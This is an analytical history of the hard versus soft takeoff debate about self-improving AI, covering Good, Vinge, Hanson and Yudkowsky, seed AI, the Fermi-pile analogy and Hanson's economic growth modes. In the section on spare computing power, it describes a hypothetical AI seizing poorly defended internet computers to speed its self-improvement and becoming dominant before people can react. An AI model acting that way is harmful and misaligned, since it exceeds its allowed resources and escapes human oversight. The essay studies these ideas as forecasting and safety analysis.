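# Hard takeoff: whether self-improving AI would advance suddenly, and how its speed shapes the response of companies and society

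## What a hard takeoff is and where the question came from

A hard takeoff is a rise in artificial intelligence (AI) from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes to months, too fast for most people outside the project to respond. A soft takeoff is the same rise spread over years or decades. Between about 1998 and 2008, a small group of writers, programmers and economists argued over which to expect, if either. Most of them thought that an AI able to improve its own design might not stop at the human level. They disagreed about how long it would take to go far beyond that level, which mattered because companies and governments would have more ways to respond over twenty years than over a weekend.

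### Good's argument

The idea of a runaway is older than either term. The British statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper he opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His argument for what the machine would do fills only a few lines. In steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
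2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good went from step 3 to step 5 without stating step 4. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

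If we accept Good's definition, the first step of the loop seems sound. People built the ultraintelligent machine, and it designs better than people do, so it should be able to build something better than itself. Even this step isn't certain, because Good compared the machine with any one person, and a large team working for years may have built it. The second step is harder to justify. The new machine designs at least as well as its maker, but it strictly follows only that it could produce another machine as good as itself. For each later machine to beat the one before it, greater ability has to keep producing better designs, and nothing in Good's steps guarantees that. J. S. Hall, a later writer on machine intelligence, argued similarly that if people can build an AI that is their equal, that AI could presumably build another equal, but it doesn't follow that either the people or the AI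 could improve themselves without limit.

Even if every step of the argument holds, it doesn't establish how long the explosion would take. Suppose the first new generation of machines takes two years to design. If each later generation takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations will be finished within four years. If each takes two years, ten generations take twenty years. If each takes twice as long as the last, ten generations take about two thousand years. Human intelligence ends up far behind in all three cases, so they fit the premises equally well, although the word "explosion" suggests the first.

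Some people did have the first case in mind. In a letter he reposted as *Re: What is the singularity?* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who became the best-known advocate of the hard-takeoff view, recalled speculating half-seriously that if computing speed doubles every two years, and AIs running on those computers take over the research, the next doubling should take one year, the one after it six months, and the one after that three. This calculation assumes that research time shrinks in step with computing speed, which is the kind of assumption Good did not have to make.

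Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and this is the only numerical forecast in his passage. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in a current textbook on AI safety, distinguishes "timelines", the wait until advanced AI arrives, from "takeoff speed", the pace of what happens afterwards. Someone can expect a long wait followed by a very fast takeoff, or the reverse.

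### Vinge's three outcomes

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the subject its most famous term, "the Singularity". He first wrote about it in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a fuller statement written as a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain.

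Vinge said more about speed than Good did, though little of it was argument. He reasoned from the past. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection can work, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments at far higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and people, and could then create still more intelligent minds in even less time. He wrote that the change might seem to humans to come "in the blink of an eye", and he mentioned a story by the novelist Greg Bear in which the major changes take hours. When he asked what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, after superhuman intelligence arrived, he admitted that he had "only analogies to point to". The essay also describes how it might never arrive. Engineers might prove unable to automate the design of increasingly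 complex hardware, and hardware performance would then level off early in the twenty-first century, before any machine became superhumanly intelligent.

Five years later, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on Vinge's version of the singularity. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely tested any one claim. Thirteen people commented, Vinge responded, and anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list for two weeks in September 1998.

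Hanson posted Vinge's reply to the list on 16 September, and it is preserved in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). Vinge had by then reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for some more years, and progress after it would be harder for people to understand than past advances. Neither claim is about speed. He then sorted the possibilities into three "for planning purposes": the singularity does not happen or nobody can recognise it, there is a hard takeoff, or there is a soft takeoff. Each could involve many different mechanisms. He saw a "high possibility" of a hard takeoff if AI was the route. Intelligence amplification, his name for making people smarter through their tools, might instead develop slowly and then be explosive once it arrived.

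Vinge also said how he would bet, though he called the exercise foolish. He thought the most likely outcome was a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution". By distribution he meant systems made of many small connected parts, an evolutionary path that had lately impressed him. The 1993 essay similarly describes networked devices becoming so widespread that human artifacts as a whole seem to wake suddenly. He ranked no singularity second, because programmers might never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's image of human society and its machines as one organism. Vinge expected Metaman to bring a very gentle takeoff.

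Vinge ranked the most violent takeoff and no takeoff at all as the two likeliest outcomes, ahead of the gentler ones. A possible explanation for this seemingly odd order is that the outcome depends on whether anyone finds a way past software complexity. If someone did, a great deal of waiting hardware would suddenly become useful. This explanation is a reconstruction, since Vinge attached no probabilities and gave no reasons for the order. The scenario he ranked likeliest is as fast as anything in the later debate, but it does not happen in one laboratory.

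In the same *Selected posts*, Hanson conceded defeat in his attempt at a focused discussion and complained that "singularity" seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do. He wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen but would not elaborate on them or defend them. The complaint is fair as far as speed goes, because in 1998 the hard takeoff had a name and was at the top of a list, but Vinge had not given a worked-out argument for ranking it there.

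### What the terms mean, and how long is "hard"

Recursive self-improvement was supposed to supply such an argument. An AI improves the design of AI, and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. In ordinary self-improvement, the system doesn't get better at making improvements. A chess program that learns from its games gets better at chess, but no better at designing chess programs. *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, a reply to Hanson in the 1998 discussion, describes evolution improving humans as B optimising A, and the AI case as C optimising C.

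A seed AI is a program built to start the process. Yudkowsky coined the term, according to *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a website about reasoning and AI. It means an AI that begins well below human level and rewrites its own source code over many rounds until it reaches or passes human reasoning. The nearest thing anyone had built was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) called it, in a sense, the first attempt at a seed AI. Eurisko consisted largely of rules of thumb written as code, and some of those rules spliced and altered other rules, including themselves. Many of the results crashed, and Eurisko discarded those and continued. As Yudkowsky acknowledged, it had no general intelligence, so it shows that a program can modify itself but not whether one could reach or pass human reasoning that way.

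Writers differ on how fast such a climb must be to count as "hard", and Yudkowsky's own definition changed within months. The glossary to *Creating Friendly AI*, from June 2001, gives days or hours. That August, Yudkowsky (2001) set no time limit in *Milestones for GISAI*, a post about the stages of building a seed AI. There, a hard takeoff means that the AI has started up a curve of self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and does not halt until the AI is well past human intelligence. A three-year climb would meet this definition if the AI did it alone.

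Other writers also defined a hard takeoff by how long it takes, but they chose different durations. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* gives a range from minutes to months. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom divided possible takeoff durations into three categories in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to a reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 6*.

| Usage | Fastest kind | Middle kind | Slowest kind |
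|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, June 2001 | Hard: hours or days | None | None |
| Yudkowsky, August 2001 | Hard: no time limit, little human input | None | None |
| LessWrong Wiki | Hard: minutes, days or months | None | Soft: years or decades |
| Bostrom, in *Superintelligence 6* | Fast: minutes to days | Moderate: months or years | Slow: decades or centuries |

The definitions differ so much that people who agree can sound as if they disagree. A three-month rise is hard under the wiki's definition, moderate under Bostrom's, and too slow to be hard under Yudkowsky's June definition. A three-year rise is soft under the wiki's definition and still moderate under Bostrom's.

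From here on, "hard takeoff" means one that lasts minutes to months and "soft takeoff" means one that lasts years or decades, so Bostrom's middle category includes some of each. The division is based on whether outsiders have time to respond. Over years they can at least notice what is happening, argue about it and pass a law, which most of them cannot do in months. A takeoff of about a year is a borderline case and is better described by its length than by either label. Takeoff is measured from the point when AI reaches roughly human level, so decades of slow progress beforehand do not make it soft. That point is hard to define, because a machine may overtake people at arithmetic long before it overtakes them at anything else.

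Speed is also distinct from locality, the degree to which a takeoff happens inside one project instead of across the whole economy. The wiki defines a hard takeoff as an abrupt local increase in capability, and Vinge's top-ranked scenario would hardly qualify under that definition. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an essay that compares the competing usages, warns against reading Hanson as a believer in slow growth. He has argued that AI could make world output double in a matter of months, but he rejects the idea of one project outstripping everyone else. The labels "fast" and "slow" add to the confusion, according to *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, because readers mix up how smooth the progress is with how soon it comes. The older labels "hard" and "soft" are a little less misleading.

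### Two email lists and a shortage of money

Most of the early debate took place by email. The Extropians mailing list served a loose movement of people who hoped technology would remove the limits on human life and intelligence. Yudkowsky started a narrower list, SL4 (short for "shock level four"), for people already comfortable with the most extreme ideas about the future, and the August 2001 definition appeared there. He was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity he founded with two backers in July 2000, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

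Technology shares had begun to collapse that spring, and investors stopped funding the ambitious AI start-ups they had backed during the boom. People in the field, including those who thought a program might remake the world in days, could no longer be sure of being paid over the next few months. Webmind, whose chief technology officer Ben Goertzel had warmly endorsed *Creating Friendly AI*, failed in 2001.

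Three positions came out of these exchanges. Yudkowsky held that a seed AI inside a single project could, within days or less, pass human level and keep improving, because it would be improving its own ability to improve. Hanson expected machine intelligence to speed up economic growth, perhaps enormously, but through small advances at many firms, with no one project leaving the rest behind. Others thought that self-improvement would stall, or that it would need people at every step for years. Vinge had included a version of this last possibility on his list.

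The participants also saw early on that how people could respond would depend on the speed of the takeoff. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky proposed a "controlled ascent" feature that would save the program and freeze it if its improvement suddenly accelerated. This precaution makes sense only if there might be no time to intervene by hand. In one of the *Selected posts*, Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians list, worried that new ideas might leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, with some people pushing ahead, others hanging back and still others trying to hold things together. He called this "social shear", and noted that shear strain often resolves itself catastrophically. Hanson answered that there have always been more ideas than anyone could put to use, and that the rate at which people can absorb change has long limited growth. Whether the takeoff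 would be sudden depends partly on whether that limit would still hold. The other question is what companies and societies could do at each speed.

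## The case for a hard takeoff

Vinge put a very hard takeoff at the top of his list without working out why. Yudkowsky tried to supply the reasons over ten years, first in replies to Hanson on the Extropians list in September 1998, then in design documents for a seed AI, and finally in a long exchange with Hanson on a blog in late 2008. Throughout, he expected a sudden rise, but his reasons shifted from the details of one design to general claims about feedback.

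### Jumps and bottlenecks

Hanson asked what the forecast was based on, if not on comparison with other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that he had designed the system and this was how he thought it would work. He thought past cases were a poor guide because no intelligence in nature rewrites itself. He wrote that a seed AI would advance in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks".

Suppose the program makes itself slightly more intelligent. If the gain is enough for it to find a further improvement, that improvement leads to another, and the program keeps improving until it meets a problem it cannot solve. If the gain is too small, the program stays where it is until people rewrite part of it or give it more computing power. So slow, steady progress would mean that people were still doing the work. Yudkowsky expected a long period of that first, with programmers adding computers and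 adjusting the code. He also allowed that the machine might run slowly enough for people to watch a jump as it happened. So a "snap" describes the pattern of improvement but doesn't specify how long it takes.

Two days later Yudkowsky listed the obstacles in the order he expected the program to overcome them. It would first have to form its own symbols, and then learn to design its own architecture, the way its parts fit together. After that it would reach human intelligence, which it could easily enhance. He then wrote "Begin guesses" before describing the part that would count as a hard takeoff. A sudden burst of optimisation would carry all the program's abilities far above the human level, and it could then build faster computing hardware. He stopped there because he thought everyone's assumptions about what came next were flawed, presumably including his own.

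Hanson's main objection was that growth usually comes from many small improvements. Yudkowsky replied that evolution shows long periods of stability broken by sudden leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. He saw the same pattern in the history of AI, with a few big successes among many failures. The successes he listed included neural networks, Eurisko, and Copycat, a program that finds analogies. He also cited Orr's genetic model, in which adaptation takes a few major mutations and far more minor ones, though this fits Hanson's view about as well as Yudkowsky's.

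Hanson answered that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress, they would fit on a page, and anyone who had read it could program AI nearly as well as an expert. Yudkowsky pointed out that the central idea of general relativity fits into two sentences and still takes years to understand. This is a good defence of large insights, but if an insight is useless without years of background, then the background is scarce too, and an AI would have to acquire it before any jump. The two men also disagreed about Lenat, who had concluded after Eurisko that most of the big insights had already been found and that progress now depended on collecting small pieces of knowledge. He set out to collect them in a project called Cyc. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wrong, and cited Cyc's failure to reach its main goals as evidence.

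Yudkowsky used the equation y′ = P(y) to distinguish a seed AI from everything before it. The AI's rate of improvement depends on the level it has already reached, whereas in the earlier cases something external, such as natural selection, sets the rate. He meant the equation to show why analogies with human history fail, and said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow it. The next day he added that nobody can settle a battle of analogies, and that a useful debate would have to be about how a specific AI design behaves.

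### What a program could do that a brain cannot

By that standard, Yudkowsky had to produce a design. In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a Published*, he announced a design document on building a general intelligence and the particular problems of making it a seed AI. "General Intelligence and Seed AI" followed in 2001. Its first milestones were modest. The parts had to work separately, and then together produce a single "choreographed" thought, meaning one whose every step the programmers had arranged in advance. In February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort of building a seed AI, self-improvement 10%, and making the AI friendly to people the remaining 10%. He thought most of the intelligence had to be there before self-improvement, so he did not see self-improvement as an easy way to get it.

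Yudkowsky made the design argument most fully that April, in the third part of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which covers the advantages that minds in general might have over human ones. He started with evolution, which keeps a change only if it helps straight away, and so almost never makes two changes that do harm separately and good together. Programmers routinely plan such changes. We should therefore expect the brain to contain many small optimisations, but its overall design may be poor, and a designer who could see the whole might do much better.

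An AI would also have abilities that no brain has. It could inspect and alter its own workings, while people cannot observe or edit their own neurons. Programmers could give it something like a sense for code, as people have a sense of sight. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a painter without a visual cortex, who has to place one dot at a time. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip performs billions of sequential steps in that time. An AI could add hardware too. By the estimates Yudkowsky used, the human line took five million years to gain a sixfold increase in prefrontal brain capacity relative to other primates. With computing power per dollar doubling every eighteen months, a sixfold increase takes 3.9 years, or less if a promising result brings in money for a bigger machine. An AI could also think as one large mind, while people have to work in groups. Yudkowsky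 wrote that one person's advantage over six chimpanzees is far greater than six people's advantage over one person.

These abilities don't start a takeoff by themselves. The paper describes several overlapping scales of development, which together give roughly this sequence:

1. The program tidies code without changing what it does, as ordinary software tools already do.
2. It improves a few small parts of itself, using measures of success that the programmers supply. They still do nearly all the work.
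3. It takes over a significant share of the work, though the programmers are better at it or have more time for it.
4. Some of its changes make it a better designer, and it notices possible improvements that it could not see before.
5. Each round of changes reveals enough new ones to pay for the next round, and the program no longer needs the programmers.

Yudkowsky called the last stage open-ended self-improvement. He contrasted it with weak self-improvement, in which an unchanging improver works on a growing stock of material. In human culture, his example, knowledge has grown exponentially because each discovery helps with others, but the brains making the discoveries have stayed much the same. He called the recursive kind strong self-improvement. Since a seed AI starts out much weaker than its programmers, he concluded that its progress might be slower than exponential at first and faster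 later, so the growth of human knowledge sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for its speed.

The paper's best argument is that nothing suggests human intelligence is a natural limit. Ours is just the first species clever enough to ask whether it is. An AI would reach our level and stay there only if every route to improvement closed at exactly that point, which would be a remarkable coincidence. This seems right, and it is a strong reason to expect AI to pass the human level if it gets that far, but the argument doesn't establish how quickly that would happen. Yudkowsky wrote in the same paper that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement would begin, or how fast progress would be afterwards.

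His readers tended to remember a more definite claim. Later that April, a member of the Extropians list attributed to Yudkowsky and others the view that an AI would write all the remaining software in the last few minutes before the singularity, then move everyone into a simulation without their noticing. In his reply, Yudkowsky objected to moving people without their consent but did not comment on the timing.

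### What the argument assumes

For all this to happen in days, the AI needs access to its own design, thought that runs much faster than ours, and spare computing power. There must also be a few large insights for it to find, and it must be able to make progress without waiting long for experiments or factories.

An AI's main advantage over its programmers is access to its own design. Without that access, it might still study AI as people do and build a successor from scratch. Self-improvement would continue, but each round would look more like an ordinary research project. Access also helps little without understanding, just as a complete map of someone's neurons would not tell that person how to become cleverer.

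Chip speed does not translate directly into speed of thought, because a brain does an enormous number of things at once, and Yudkowsky recognised that a machine would have to use much of its speed to imitate this. Even so, an AI that thought only a hundred times faster than a person would do a year of thinking in under four days. But if the computation were so heavy that the AI thought at human speed, a problem that takes a good researcher a year would also take the AI a year. Running many copies at once might help, but not with steps that have to be done one after another.

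In the 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky described how spare computing power might start a takeoff. In his scenario, an AI running on a thousand processors has enough improvements in mind to keep it busy for fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more. He supposed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make it only ten times faster at improving itself. At that rate, the fifty years of work would take five, which is still a soft takeoff. But he argued that every later improvement would also run on 10,000 times the hardware, so it would be more likely to lead to others, and the pace would rise further, though whether it would rise enough is disputed. *The Curve of Capability*, a later essay on LessWrong, uses everyday computing to argue the opposite. Its author once added half a megabyte of memory to a home computer and, about two decades later,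 2,048 megabytes to another. Both upgrades felt about the same because both doubled the existing memory. If each doubling brings the same gain, a 10,000-fold increase brings only about thirteen such gains. And if the AI already fills all the hardware it can get, it has to wait for someone to make more.

Without large insights, there is less reason to expect a sudden jump. An AI that had to find thousands of small improvements might find them faster than people do, and might speed up as it went, but its progress would be rapid but fairly continuous.

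The assumption about experiments and factories is probably the most fragile. The argument treats thinking as the slow part of research. But if each new design needs a month of testing, ten designs in succession take ten months. A cleverer designer might waste fewer tests and need only three, but those would still take three months. Factories are slower still. Yudkowsky's early solution was nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom. In a definition from November 1999, he had the AI redesign itself until it either reached the limits of the available hardware or became intelligent enough to create such "rapid infrastructure". In that version, the takeoff either runs out of hardware or depends on a second technology that did not exist and that the AI would also have to develop quickly.

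An AI could pass the human level without one or two of these advantages, but a rise within days needs nearly all of them. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, a later paper, defines a hard takeoff as an AI quickly gaining various advantages and becoming a dominant power before people can properly react. This definition is useful for thinking about danger, but it assumes that the rise would be fast, which the list of advantages was supposed to show.

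### The atomic pile and the chimpanzee

By 2008 Yudkowsky relied less on the details of a design. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts from their 2008 exchange, in which "foom" became the participants' word for a very fast rise through self-improvement. Among the factors that could put one competitor far ahead of the rest, Yudkowsky stressed "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work.

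His best-known illustration of this is the first nuclear reactor, which he described in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked layers of graphite and uranium into a pile. When a uranium atom splits it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one split atom that split another. The reaction grows by itself when k is above 1 and dies away when k is below 1, unless something keeps supplying neutrons. Fermi calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th layer and the 57th. On 2 December, with 57 layers in place, his team drew out the last control rod in stages. After each pull the radiation rose and levelled off, until one more pull of twelve inches brought k to 1.0006 and the radiation kept rising. Its intensity doubled every two minutes, and Fermi let the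 pile run for 28 minutes.

The difference between a k of 0.9994 and one of 1.0006 is tiny, but the pile behaves quite differently on either side, so it would have been dangerous to assume that 57 layers would act much like 56. Yudkowsky suggested asking, by analogy, how many further improvements each improvement to a self-improving AI sets off on average. He called the analogy inexact because neutrons do the same thing over and over, whereas an AI cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to keep inventing new ones.

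The example shows convincingly that a process can change character at a threshold without much warning, but not that what follows is fast. With k at 1.0006, the number of neutrons takes about 1,155 generations to double. In the pile this took two minutes, because an average generation lasted about a tenth of a second. If an AI had the same k but each round of improvement took a week, the doubling would take 22 years. Readers raised a related objection at the time. One pointed out that Fermi had a model precise enough to predict which layer would matter, and another noted that Yudkowsky had not yet produced one that put numbers on his prediction.

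The comparison with chimpanzees is about how much ability a modest change in design can bring. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material, by the figure Yudkowsky used, and their lines separated only a few million years ago, yet humans have writing and cities. He guessed that apes that had to model each other's behaviour became better at modelling themselves, which helped with language, which made politics possible, which rewarded quick wits. On this account, natural selection kept its usual pace but came upon a run of improvements, each of which opened the way to the next.

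Yudkowsky did not claim much for the details. He admitted that fossils make it hard to tell what came first, and that this was a sample of one, from a process very unlike human thought. The case does suggest that there may be a region between ape and human ability where small changes have large effects, and an AI might cross such a region without its makers expecting it. But our ancestors took millions of years to cross it. To argue for a hard takeoff, Yudkowsky had to add that an AI's rounds of improvement would be far shorter than evolution's. He contrasted a fivefold growth in brain size over five million years with an AI that spreads onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. This comparison again assumes that spare computing power is available.

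### How narrow is the path to a soft takeoff?

The 2008 argument ended in a stronger claim. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that is good at improving other things should either "flatline, or FOOM" when it turns to improving itself, and progress at anything like a human pace is extremely unlikely. Yudkowsky reasoned that a soft takeoff needs returns to diminish at just the right rate, within a range he compared to a keyhole. The AI stops improving if returns diminish a little too fast, and its improvement accelerates out of control if they diminish a little too slowly.

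We can test this with the pile. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeoff means ten doublings of ability, roughly a thousandfold gain, and that k and the length of a round stay fixed. We can then work out which values of k make the takeoff last between one and fifty years.

| Length of one round | Values of k for a takeoff of 1 to 50 years |
|---|---|
| One day | 1.0004 to 1.019 |
| One month | 1.012 to 1.78 |
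| One year | 1.15 to 1,024 |

If a round of self-improvement takes a day, only a very narrow range of k produces a soft takeoff. If it takes a month, k can be anything from just above 1 to nearly 1.8, and if it takes a year the range is enormous. The argument that a soft takeoff is unlikely therefore depends on rounds being short, which feedback alone doesn't establish. In a real AI, k would change, and rounds might get shorter as the AI improved, so a takeoff could begin softly and end hard. Such a takeoff would neither stop nor explode at the outset, and it would give people some years to notice.

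Yudkowsky also defended the claim in a more modest form. He argued that processes in the universe run at every speed from nearly instantaneous to geologically slow, and that an AI has no particular reason to advance at one of the few speeds people find comfortable. This is a sensible warning against assuming that the future will run at our pace, but it carries less weight because we know that people would build the first such AI on human schedules, with hardware from human factories. Goetz, a critic in the same debate, complained that when he said the climb to the first genius-level AI might happen on a human timescale, Yudkowsky kept replying that the process must eventually become much faster. Both statements can be true. Goetz also thought that Yudkowsky was treating arguments that a sudden takeoff is possible as proof that it is inevitable, and the table supports Goetz on this point.

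Yudkowsky doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff, because real progress would include too many jumps, obstacles and lucky finds. He therefore kept to a qualitative forecast, although "days, not years" is a quantity. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from the exchange, he asked how much faster Intel's engineers would improve their chips if they had computers from ten years in the future, and admitted that he couldn't answer. Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he acknowledged that nobody had formally modelled smarter agents building still smarter ones. By then he called the unknown "returns on cognitive reinvestment", a phrase that *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets beside other writers' terms. It means how much further improvement results from earlier gains, whether those came from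 better algorithms or from buying more or faster computers.

### The dates, and the systems people built

In March 1999, another member of the Extropians list quoted Yudkowsky's timeline back to him. Yudkowsky had given 2020 as the most realistic date for a seed AI to go far beyond human intelligence, and 2006 as the most optimistic date for his own project. He expected "nanowar", a war fought with nanotechnology, before 2015 and possibly as early as 2003. The other member compared people who talked this way to Scientologists. Yudkowsky replied that there was no "mysterious protective field" to save humanity from its own mistakes, so people had to take such possibilities seriously.

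Both his realistic and his optimistic dates put the war before the AI, which helps explain his hurry. He wrote in the same post that the movement had less money than time or brains. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set out the technologies and efforts he thought would bring about the Singularity, with a seed AI as the chosen method.

Neither the war nor the seed AI came by its predicted date. In 2020 the leading AI systems were neural networks that learned from large amounts of data, and people designed their successors. The missed dates don't directly show how fast a takeoff would be, but they count against Yudkowsky's method. In 1998 he set aside historical comparisons on the grounds that he knew how his own design would behave, but nobody ever got that design to work.

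The systems that did succeed only partly fit Yudkowsky's picture. A modern AI gets most of its abilities from training, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. People write the training program but not the weights, so a system that read its own source code would find a fairly short learning procedure and very little of what it had learned. Yudkowsky's 1998 design allowed for small learned components, but he expected that a programmer, and later the AI, could read and revise the structure as a whole. A reader of his 2008 posts had already objected that a working AI would probably consist of a small program and a vast mass of learned numbers, which the AI might find as hard to understand as we find our own brains.

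Other parts of the case have lasted better. Neural networks were on his 1998 list of big successes, and developers can copy a trained system and run it on more machines, as he said they would. Later, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he expected the decisive jump to come when AIs became able to do AI theory themselves. This doesn't depend on hand-written code, because a system can invent a better way to train the next one without being able to read its own weights.

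Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* credits the term "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky and applies it to everything from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing most of it. By that definition, the second stage of his 2002 sequence counts as recursive self-improvement, long before any takeoff. After a system improves the training recipe, a better system has to be trained before it can make the next improvement, and training a large model takes weeks or months. If rounds of improvement stay that long, the second row of the table is a better guide than the first.

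## The case for gradual and widely shared growth

In his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson wrote that they agreed machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed about how likely one hand-coded AI was to change suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

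These odds reflected a difference in method. Hanson relied on ideas that economists had already used to explain many episodes of growth, while Yudkowsky relied on ideas he had developed himself. Hanson therefore thought it was up to Yudkowsky to show why the untested ideas should be preferred.

### Processor speed and economic growth

Vinge had argued that progress would leap ahead once machines could run thought experiments faster than brains can. In *Singularity*, an Extropians post of 7 September, Hanson (1998) reduced this to the claim that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors that do the thinking. He compared the claim with the growth of world product, the total value of what the world produces. Growth sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years until about 1900, although human brains got no faster. During the twentieth century computers became enormously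 faster, but the growth rate hardly changed. Hanson added that even if speed did matter, someone would still have to say how much progress a given increase in speed brings.

Hal Finney answered the same day that computers might still do too little of the world's thinking to affect the figures. Once their combined power was thousands or millions of times humanity's, problem-solving might grow by a similar factor. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument. If total computing power is what matters, and it keeps growing at its 1998 rate even after it dominates the economy, the economy would double about every two years. That is far faster than any economic growth in history, but ten doublings would still take about twenty years.

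Yudkowsky gave his best answer to this kind of reasoning ten years later. He argued that the pace of computer improvement depends on engineers, and that all the past figures come from engineers whose neurons run at the same speed. If better-designed minds thinking a million times faster took over the work, he would be "downright indignant" to see progress slow down. This is a good reason to distrust the two-year figure, which assumes that a rate set by human engineers would continue after they stopped doing the engineering. But it isn't a basis for another figure. Yudkowsky said his view could support "things should speed up here" but not a claim that a doubling time would be cut in half. Getting from two years to two weeks requires five or six halvings.

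Responding to Yudkowsky's view that evolution had made sudden leaps, Hanson (1998) accepted that there may have been breakthroughs, but said they seemed to raise the rate of growth first and the level only later. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not increase a hundredfold in a few years. Similarly, someone whose savings start to earn 10% instead of 1% will eventually be much richer, but not immediately. Hanson concluded that history gives some support to faster growth in future, but very little to "AI gods in a few weeks".

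Yudkowsky replied that no earlier case involved an intelligence rewriting itself. Hanson thought human culture came close enough. Adults choose what to teach the young, so a culture can change itself, including its ability to make further changes. He expected AIs to evolve in the same way, with successful designs copied and varied across a population. Yudkowsky later classed cultural change as weak self-improvement because it leaves human brains the same, but he had not shown how much altering them would add.

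They also disagreed about what to measure. Yudkowsky wrote that he neither knew nor cared about world economic growth, and that he expected a superintelligence with a billion times a human's raw power. In a third post, of 18 September, Hanson (1998) objected that machines were already that much faster than people at arithmetic. He proposed measuring intelligence by the income a thinker can earn, since income reflects an ability to solve problems people actually have. This measure works well for an AI that sells its services, but it would miss one that kept all its work inside the project and used it to improve itself, which is the case Yudkowsky was worried about.

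### A sequence of growth modes

In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, posted to the Extropians list in June 1998, Hanson (1998) wrote that the world economy was doubling every 15 years. He said that within the next 50 years or so it might move to a faster "mode", with a doubling time between one month and four years.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised May 2000) gives the full argument, using 54 estimates of world product going back to two million BC. The economic historian Brad De Long derived most of these from population figures by assuming that consumption per person stayed roughly constant for most of history. Hanson fitted several curves to the series. A smoothly accelerating curve goes to infinity in 2004 and misses the data by 10% on average, while a curve made of three successive periods of steady exponential growth misses by only 1.7%.

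| Mode | World product doubles every | Begins to dominate | Doublings it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 |

In Hanson's model, farming and industry were still growing together in 2000. This is why the last row seems to conflict with the economy's doubling time of about 15 years in 2000, and with industry being under way well before 2020. If the old mode alone would produce x and the new one y, the model takes total output to be (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). The economy switches abruptly to the bigger of the two when a is large, and changes very slowly when a is close to zero. The best fit gives a value of 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Better farming freed workers for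 industry and industry improved farming, so the two grew together for a long time.

Hanson then asked how fast the economy would grow after one more change like the earlier ones. Farming had grown about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. Hunting, in turn, had grown about 150 times faster than the brains of the largest-brained animals before it, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each ratio gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.3 or 2.1 weeks. The date of the change is much less certain. It could fall anywhere from 1976, already past when he wrote, to 2120, depending on what is assumed to be similar between growth modes.

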